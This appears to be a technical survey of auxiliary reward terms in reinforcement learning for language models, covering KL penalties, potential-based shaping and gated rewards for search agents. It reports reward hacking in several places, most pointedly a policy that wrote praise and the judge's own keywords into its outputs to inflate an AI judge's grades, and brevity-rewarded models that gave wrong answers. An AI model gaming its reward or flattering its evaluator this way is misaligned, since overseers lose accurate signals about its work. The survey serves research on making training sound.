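# Auxiliary reward terms in reinforcement learning: stabilising training on a gameable reward, and the loss of output diversity

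## Policy gradients, gameable rewards and what an added term does

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so as to score higher. An auxiliary reward term is a quantity that trainers add to the main reward. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, to make it solve problems correctly or answer in ways people like. The reward only approximates what the developers want, and a model trained hard enough on it tends to find outputs that score well but are bad. Training can also stall or collapse. Trainers therefore add terms such as a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a bonus for randomness, or a small reward for brevity or a required format. These terms can stabilise training, but they can also change what the model produces, including how varied its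 outputs are.

### How a policy-gradient update works

A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained is called the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to output y given the prompt x. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ, the numbers inside the network, to raise the expected reward J(θ), which is the average score over prompts and the policy's own outputs.

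Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Policy-gradient methods estimate from samples which way to move the parameters. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, uses this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more probable. R(x, y) is the reward for that output, and E is the average over prompts and sampled outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, write the formula out for language models, where the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A single reward for the whole answer therefore pushes the probabilities of all its tokens in the same direction, whether or not each step was useful.

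If every reward is positive, the formula raises the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, and favours better answers only by raising theirs more. This works on average but is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the policy's expected score on that prompt, from each reward. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for answers that beat the baseline and negative for those that fall short. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. A well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less erratic. The whole procedure is a loop that samples outputs, scores them, computes their advantages, and makes above-baseline outputs more likely and the others less likely.

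The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are over the rewards in the group. This step is called group normalisation. Training with it, using 64 answers per question, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

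A small case shows what the formula does. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers and the grader wrongly marks one of them 0. The mean is 0.875, and, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) works out, the misgraded answer gets an advantage of −2.47 while each of its seven siblings gets +0.35. The update pushes hard against a correct answer because of a grading slip. (Dividing by the standard deviation has further side effects, which matter once trainers have to weigh several rewards against each other.)

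### Rewards that can be gamed

Training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the trainers want (the intended objective). They can usually check the intended objective only by separate evaluation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proxies now in use by the source of the judgement: a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), another AI system acting as judge, or a program that checks answers or runs tests. A reward model may have learned that people like a confident tone. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

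Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while the intended objective stagnates or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea by calling a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the owner rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable in this example. But over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant and therefore useless as a guide.

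That theorem concerns what could happen somewhere in the space of policies, and it doesn't establish whether a given training run will reach such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to practice, which counts a run as hacking when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. In one of its cases, autonomous cars rewarded for average traffic speed block a highway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. This stricter test doesn't count a run as hacking if its true reward rises for a while and then loses half the gain, even though the proxy was misleading throughout the decline.

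### The added term

With an auxiliary term, the quantity the trainer optimises becomes

total reward = primary reward + λ × auxiliary term

where the primary reward is the main proxy, such as a correctness check, and the coefficient λ sets how much the addition counts. Some auxiliary terms score the output, for instance for being short. Others depend on the policy's probabilities, and two of these come up constantly. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

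H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

It is zero when one output is certain and largest when all outputs are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds it with a positive coefficient. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree, and it grows large when the policy concentrates on outputs to which the reference model assigns very low probability. A KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, either from the reward, so that it passes through the advantage calculation, or directly from the training objective. PPO for language models usually includes the penalty in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* applies it in the objective for GRPO, to keep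 the advantages simple.

Adding a reward term changes what the model is trained to do as well as how it learns to do it. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained small language models on mathematics with a reward for correctness plus a reward for staying under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model trained on correctness alone gave the right answer (4) in 205 tokens. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, it answered "1" in a boxed template, using eight tokens. Across their runs, the total reward kept rising while correctness collapsed, because brevity is much easier to achieve than correctness. Neither reward was faulty by itself, but their sum was a new proxy that the model gamed.

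### What "unstable" can mean

Trainers say they add terms for stability, and the word covers at least three different failures.

During reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while quality falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score kept rising. More comparison data helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the logarithm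 of the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore only about doubles the divergence up to which the gain keeps growing.

A run can also stop learning when nothing is wrong with the reward. If every answer in a group scores the same, each score equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. This is common. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient signal, many of them because the model already got every answer right. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained agents on simulated household tasks, found an average of 42%, varying between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next; early in training, the typical cause was that every attempt failed. A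 KL penalty does not restore the missing reward signal. *ExTra* (2026) proves for GRPO that the reward part of the gradient vanishes for such a group whatever the parameters are, leaving only the pull towards the reference model from a separate KL penalty, if the trainer uses one.

Updates can also swing wildly when the rewards, the value estimates or the weights on the samples vary too much. *Luck Is Not Skill* calculates that with a 5% error rate, grading errors alone will create score differences in 34% of groups of eight correct answers. Stale data can also cause this variation. To save time, large systems generate outputs on some machines while others update the model, so the outputs come from a slightly older policy. The standard correction weights each output by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the older one was, and a few outputs can get very large weights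 and dominate the update. Huang and colleagues found that the effective number of samples collapsed shortly before accuracy did.

They also added a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, to the reward when training on outputs up to twelve updates old. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. They tested only one small coefficient on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on hardware picked as a stress test, so a different penalty could still help. They did steady their runs without changing the reward, by taking smaller steps whenever a few outputs dominated and by using a better baseline. Language-model training is not normally so unstable. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists high variance among the main challenges for reinforcement learning, but also cites evidence that extensive pretraining lets language models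 train stably over a meaningful range without aggressive noise reduction.

One failure can make another worse. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the update gets noisier. *DAPO* (2025) countered this by sampling until every prompt in the batch had mixed results. A fix for one failure often doesn't help with another. A brevity reward gives eight correct answers of different lengths different scores, which restores the gradient but adds a second score that the model can game. A KL penalty may limit the exploitation of a flawed proxy but leave groups with tied scores as uninformative as before.

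### Four answers to one prompt

To illustrate the first of these failures, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. A and B are equally good, and a trainer who cares about variety would like to keep both. C is mediocre. D is an exploit, a worthless answer that takes advantage of a flaw in the grader.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True value | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
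| B (equally good) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C (mediocre) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.395 |
| D (exploit) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.005 |

The starting policy has an expected true value of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.395 × 0.4 = 0.758. Its expected proxy reward is slightly higher, about 0.766, because of D.

Suppose the model is now trained on the proxy alone, and each answer has one adjustable number that sets its probability, as in the one-step analysis in *Small steps no more* (2025). On average, an update changes that number in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. D has by far the largest advantage, about +0.73 against +0.23 for A and B. But the model produces D once in 200 tries and A half the time, so A gains most at first, almost entirely at the expense of C. The run would look successful at this stage, because the true value climbs towards 1 and D's share even shrinks for a while, since A is growing so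 much faster.

As C disappears from the outputs, the average proxy reward approaches 1.0, which is what A and B receive, so their advantages shrink to zero. A group containing only A's and B's gives no gradient because all its rewards are equal. D is now the only answer clearly above the baseline, so it becomes more likely each time it is sampled. With group normalisation, seven A's and one D give D an advantage of +2.47 and each A −0.35, the same arithmetic as for the misgraded answer with the signs reversed. Once the average passes 1.0, A and B are below the baseline, and sampling them makes them less likely. Training ends with all the probability on D, a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true value of zero. Under the test in *Correlated Proxies*, this run would count as hacking only after the true value dropped below 0.758, when D makes up about a quarter of the outputs.

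In the long run, the policy will not lose D before finding it. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that in this one-step setting the updates never shrink an answer's probability fast enough to stop the policy from sampling it again. *Small steps no more* proved that the policy converges to the highest-reward answer with probability 1 for any constant step size. That second proof assumes that no two answers have equal rewards, which A and B violate, though the paper conjectures that the result holds anyway. Both results concern unlimited training, whereas a real run may well stop on the plateau where A and B still hold nearly all the probability. Stopping in time is therefore one defence against convergence to D. Another is a KL penalty, which changes where training converges by penalising divergence from the starting policy. Moving all the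 probability to D means a divergence of log 200, about 5.3, while moving it all to A means only log 2, about 0.7.

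## Bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged

Added rewards misled agents long before anyone used them to train language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, quoted in lecture slides by Klassen (2016). It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

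Other agents have learned similar loops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, giving the agent a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse with practice, as it learned to collect the bonus indefinitely without reaching the goal.

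### Why a one-sided bonus pays for loops

In these problems the agent makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state s′. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full, and less than 1 if they count for less. (For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token.)

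In an example from Klassen's slides, four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three forward steps between positions. Each of these steps now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent can increase its return without limit by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal. Discounting can remove this incentive, because each loop delays the 100, but here it does so only if γ is below about 0.995.

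### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which gives each state a number. It might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is.

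The proof, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) set it out in *Calculus on MDPs*, adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, and a path that never ends leaves only −Φ(s₀). The policy has no influence over the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the task.

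In Klassen's example, suppose the four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal also has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings a penalty of 3.

| | No bonus | One-sided bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One lap (forward and back) | −2 | +1 | −2 |
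| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

The lap receives a total bonus of zero, so the penalty for its two steps is unchanged. Both routes to the goal gain exactly 9, which is −Φ(s₀).

When an episode stops after finitely many steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where the agent ends up. An agent that ran out of time would therefore receive extra reward for being near the goal. Forbes and colleagues credit the remedy to Marek Grześ, who in 2017 proposed setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that this applies even to episodes that the trainer cuts off at a step limit.

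Leaving the best policy unchanged also depends on the factor γ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress through a manipulation task and uses that estimate as the potential. It starts from the plain difference in progress between two states, then derives the discounted form to preserve the optimum. With γ below 1, the plain difference would add a small extra reward, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), at every step, which would encourage a robot to linger when the task is nearly done.

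### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any bonus on transitions that does not have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus can still be harmless in other environments. In the four-position example, a one-sided bonus of 1 would have been harmless because a lap would still lose 1. But the designer would have to know that each step carries a penalty of 1. Without that penalty, the same bonus would reward loops.

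The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states. Designers usually know something, for instance that an agent on a grid can't jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is still the only safe one under such partial knowledge, provided that wherever two different states could come next, the agent might be able to choose between them. A designer who knows the task completely can safely use other forms too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

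Text generation is a special case because each token lengthens the text, so the model never returns to an earlier state and can't collect bonuses repeatedly by going around a loop. Without discounting, and with a potential of zero at the end of the answer, the condition is that the bonuses along an answer must add up to the same total for every complete answer to the prompt. A reward for brevity fails this condition because it gives shorter answers a larger total.

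### The bonus as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what a bonus does in Q-learning if it changes no policy's rank. Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of its error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where r is the reward and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

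Wiewiora compared two learners. The first receives the shaping bonus. The second receives no bonus, but starts with the first learner's initial estimates plus Φ(s) for every action in state s. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error changes by the same amount, because its estimate for s′ contributes an extra γΦ(s′) and its estimate for s contributes an extra −Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make identical updates. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the estimates for those actions, so the learners also behave identically. A potential-based bonus is thus equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects.

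Similarly, in policy-gradient methods the potential acts as a baseline. For any policy, the shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of each action in it by Φ(s), so the advantage, which is the difference between them, stays the same. In GRPO with one reward for the whole answer, the bonuses have no effect, because they add up to −Φ(prompt) for every answer in the group and subtracting the group mean removes them. Such a bonus can help only if the trainer gives separate credit to individual steps.

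### Finite training

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". A bad potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning arbitrarily, and a shaping reward that looks safe in theory can still make a real training run collapse. Wiewiora gave the same warning, based on the equivalence between potential-based shaping and initial value estimates. When an agent has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

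Even an ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential for an agent on a 25 × 25 grid, so every optimal action had a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action had a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its initial value estimates were zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. When the estimates start at 1, every untried action looks better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a poor action tried early can look better than any untried one, and the agent may stick with it.

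Discounting can give the bonus the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, moving from a state with potential 100 to one with potential 101 gives a bonus of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, which slightly penalises progress. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential of all non-terminal states can correct for badly chosen initial estimates. But because the potential of terminal states must stay at zero, adding the constant can also make ending the episode look much too good or much too bad.

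### Potentials that depend on the policy

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the best policy. The sum still telescopes as long as the bonus for entering a state and the deduction for leaving it use the same value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that this proof does not by itself cover a potential that depends on hidden features of the learner, and treats dependence on the current policy as a separate case.

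One published method is flawed because of this difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to turn any advice into a safe bonus, so they learned a potential for each state and action from the advice while the agent was learning its policy. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that it does not. After the sum telescopes, the remaining term is the current potential of the action the agent is about to take, which is the initial zero only at the first step. Because this term differs between actions, it can change which one looks best.

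In a test on a 2 × 2 grid, an adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy, but then good advice slowed learning. Another method worked better. It leaves the reward unchanged, biases the choice of actions towards the advice, and fades that bias to zero during training.

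Forbes and colleagues give a general condition for a bonus to leave the best policy unchanged. The expected value of what remains after the sum telescopes must not depend on the agent's current action. They meet this condition by adding an exploration bonus as usual during the episode and subtracting the full amount, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. This works if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. The bonus can still guide exploration because the subtraction comes so late that the agent is slow to connect it with its earlier actions. Some designers of diversity bonuses claim the same kind of invariance.

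### A gameable reward stays gameable

Even with a fixed potential and unlimited training, the theorem only preserves the best policy for the original reward, the one to which the designer adds the bonus. If that reward is a gameable proxy, its best policy is the exploit. In the earlier example of four answers to one prompt, a potential-based bonus adds the same amount to every answer, so the exploit D stays 0.5 ahead of the good answers A and B. A and B stay tied, so the bonus gives the model no reason to keep both. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that, for agents with a goal, shaping cannot create a preference for ending at the goal if the original reward doesn't favour that over ending elsewhere.

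To put A ahead of D, an added term must lower D's reward by over 0.5 more than it lowers A's, and that changes the optimum. A term therefore cannot both correct a bad proxy and preserve the proxy's best policy. KL penalties, entropy bonuses and rewards for format or brevity all treat some answers differently from others, so they can demote an exploit, but they can also demote a good answer, and no policy-invariance theorem rules that out.

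## How a second reward can keep training from collapsing

A trainer who knows what is wrong with a reward can add a second one to change which outputs score best. A bonus that preserves the best policy cannot repair the fault. The second reward can remove the gain from a known exploit, give the policy something to learn from when the primary reward scores outputs equally, or supplement a learned judge with a check that is harder to game. Much of the evidence comes from search agents, which are language models that look up documents, often several times, before answering a question.

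Trainers usually score these agents by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. Exact match is 1 if the two are the same, ignoring details such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" gets an exact match score of 0 and an F1 of 0.67.

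### Penalising a known failure

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that training on F1 alone was prone to collapse. The score dropped sharply because the agent answered a much smaller share of the questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed fairly steady. A wrong answer and no answer both get an F1 of zero, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to keep trying questions it is failing. This was not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the proxy reward fell too. Training got stuck on not answering even though this was never the best policy under F1, since a guess will sometimes share a word with the reference.

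The fix subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. Giving no answer then scored below a wrong answer, and training no longer collapsed. The table shows average exact match over seven sets of test questions.

| Training reward | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| F1 with both penalties | 0.429 | 0.321 |

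An agent could avoid both penalties by making one pointless search and giving a nonsense answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing actions risks reward hacking, but their agents got better at the task.

Other penalties have done harm. In *PiCA* (2026), a search agent trained on F1 with a small penalty for every search learned faster at first, then collapsed after step 100. An added reward for useful intermediate steps prevented this. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) subtracted 0.2 whenever an agent made a duplicate or invalid query. The agent behaved more steadily but performed worse in the end, apparently because the penalty discouraged it from finding as many relevant documents as it could. Xu and colleagues penalised the agent for skipping something it always needed to do, whereas a penalty for every search also discourages the searches that a hard question requires.

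### Breaking ties

On hard questions, exact match often gives every answer in a group a score of zero, which leaves no reward gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on three different rewards, with three random seeds for each. Training on exact match gave the worst results at every seed, even when the trained models were evaluated by exact match. The better results with F1 fit the idea that partial credit gives the policy more to learn from.

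One of the three rewards was F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to an answer that had the right format but shared no words with the reference. Suppose that eight answers are all completely wrong and one of them is also badly formatted. Without the floor, all eight get zero and the policy learns nothing. With it, the seven well-formatted answers get the same advantages as if they had been right and the other one wrong, but the policy learns only the format. Once all eight answers are well formatted but still completely wrong, they all get 0.1 and the policy again learns nothing.

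Learning the format can still help a lot early in training, when a program may be unable to find the answer in a malformed output. How strictly the trainer enforces the format also matters. *Search-P1* (2026) compared a rule that gave zero reward for any formatting error with a softer one that gave partial reward. Under the strict rule, the agent made so many errors that it got almost no reward in the first steps. Training converged much faster under the softer rule. A format reward can also help late in training. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a base model, one without instruction training, and used no KL penalty. The model sometimes drifted into nonsense later in training, and the paper credits a format reward with making training steadier.

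A single reward for the final answer also reinforces useless searches, a related problem that extra rewards for individual steps address. *CriticSearch* (2025) reports that training on the outcome alone collapsed after around 400 steps, and that also scoring each search turn largely prevented this. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to judge whether its searches had found enough. Without extra reward terms, performance peaked midway through training and then fell sharply. A penalty for relying on these assessments mostly prevented the drop, and adding a reward for the assessments gave the best results, but training became unstable again when that reward had too little weight.

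None of this means that F1 alone always fails. Jayadas and colleagues also trained on F1 without a floor, and their agent never stopped answering. They say that what triggers that collapse remains an open question. One possibility is that they stopped too soon. They compared checkpoints up to about step 312 at most, whereas the outcome-only run in *CriticSearch* lasted until about step 400. (Step counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable, since a step can involve more or less data.)

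### A search agent that gamed its added terms

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes in unusual detail how added rewards kept a run going and were then gamed. It covers one practitioner's experiments on a small budget. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia. When trained on F1 alone, it made more and more searches, many of them nearly identical, but its answers did not improve. The run collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600.

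The fuller reward added four terms to F1. One rewarded grounding, measured by how much of the answer's wording appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. With these terms, the agent kept training past the point where the F1-only run had collapsed.

Verma first added the terms to F1, each with its own coefficient. At step 500 the agent scored about 26.8% on exact match with held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but held-out exact match had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of answers counted as grounded, and the agent was making about one search per question. This is roughly the behaviour the sum rewarded, because one search followed by an answer copied from the results earns most of the added reward whether or not the answer is right. That approach works poorly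 on questions that need two or three searches. At around step 1,302 the run broke down completely, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

The repair was to pay the added terms in proportion to correctness:

reward = f + f·σ(f) × (grounding − penalties)

Here f is the F1 score and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor f·σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1. Suppose the added terms for tidy behaviour total 0.4. Under the simple sum, a completely wrong but tidy answer earns 0.4, more than the 0.3 for an untidy answer with an F1 of 0.3. Under the gated reward, the agent can no longer collect the added terms for a completely wrong answer, so that answer earns 0, while the partly right one still earns 0.3.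 A right and tidy answer earns 1.29.

Unlike an on–off switch, this smooth factor gives a partly correct answer part of the added reward. This helps in practice because the policy is rewarded for improving before it gets everything right. Verma also prefers the smooth factor because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that should not matter here, because the policy-gradient formula multiplies ∇ log π by the value of the reward and never differentiates the reward.

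The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong. Such an answer scores zero whether the agent searched once or twenty times, so the gated reward discourages excess searching only on questions that the agent gets at least partly right. If every answer in a group is completely wrong, they all tie again at zero. Verma warns that on a very hard task this can leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

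A bonus can also harm training even when only correct answers earn it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generated 50 candidate reward functions and trained a model with each. One of the worst gave bonuses for correct answers, with the largest for those reached in at most 30 words of thinking. The model trained with it had an F1 score of 0.059, compared with 0.609 for the basic rewards alone. The paper recommends always keeping the basic correctness rewards on.

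### How far the search-agent evidence goes

In Verma's comparisons, the run with a simple sum did not collapse but got worse, so the added terms kept training from collapsing, while the gate made what the agent learned more useful. This run fared better than the one that broke down at step 1,302, so the two probably differed in more than the gate. Replacing the correctness-dependent factor with a fixed one also gave poor results.

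It is much less clear which of the four added terms mattered. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250 and had not started the one without the repetition penalty. The agent spammed searches when all four terms were missing, but whether the search penalty itself prevents spamming is still untested.

The accuracy figures are also unreliable. Verma evaluated the final agent twice, both times on 500 questions per dataset, and got averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. This gap, which the book leaves unresolved, is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that indicates the reward hacking. The fall is still plausible because the sum clearly rewards tidy wrong answers, but its size is uncertain.

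Verma argues that the multi-term runs survived because each term pushes the policy in a different direction, so grounding or cost can still supply a gradient when F1 no longer does. This is partly right, because the added terms can break ties among correct answers. But if every answer in a group has an F1 of 0, the gate sets every added term to zero and there is no gradient. With the gated reward, the added terms can therefore help only where the agent already has some success.

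Verma points out that the explanation also needs the terms to vary independently, but a later chapter of the same book reports that they are correlated. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers better and to spend more on searches. Verma blames this correlation for the failure of another method, which normalised each term separately. The argument for several directions is based on which runs avoided collapse, without any measurement of the gradients.

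A simpler explanation is that the added terms penalise searching, which F1 does not. Some of the benefit might not depend on what an added signal contains, since *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that an auxiliary training signal could help an agent even with its content shuffled. A single reward also doesn't always lead to collapse. In Verma's own experiments, an earlier agent trained on correctness alone improved and then levelled off at around step 2,000.

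Together, the studies give good evidence that a second reward can rescue a failing search agent, but they only weakly support any particular choice of reward. Agents trained on F1 alone stopped answering in one study, searched too much in another, and did neither in a third, so a trainer has to see how a run fails before choosing a term to prevent that failure.

### Anchoring a learned judge

Many tasks have no reference answer for a program to check against, so trainers use another model as the judge. These judges have biases that the model being trained can exploit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, all of which earlier work had tried to remove. The reward models also favoured the styles of particular language models.

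*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit the model that graded it. The Qwen team was training the policy to predict how the software that agents use would respond, such as what a terminal would display after a command. A judge model graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality. The reward was five times the average grade, so it ranged from 5 to 25. The policy began to insert remarks into its predictions saying that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

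For some of the data, the team had programs that could check a prediction, giving 0 for a failure and 25 for a pass. They combined the judge's score and this check in a ratio of 9 to 1. Adding praise to a prediction doesn't change the result of a program that tests whether a file listing is correct, so this part of the reward stays tied to accuracy.

But the check alone can't have kept training from collapsing. Suppose the ratio means that each answer's reward is 90% judge and 10% check. Failing the check then lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average grade by one point adds 4.5. Praise that made a prediction fail the check would still increase the total reward if it raised the average grade by more than about 0.56 points. If the praise didn't affect the check, or if there was no check, nothing would offset the gain.

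The team made two other changes at the same time. They instructed the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so inserting praise there earned no reward. They also extracted the prediction from the rest of the output to keep the policy's reasoning out of the judge's input. They report that training was stable with these measures but do not separate their effects, so the changes to the judge may have mattered more than the anchor.

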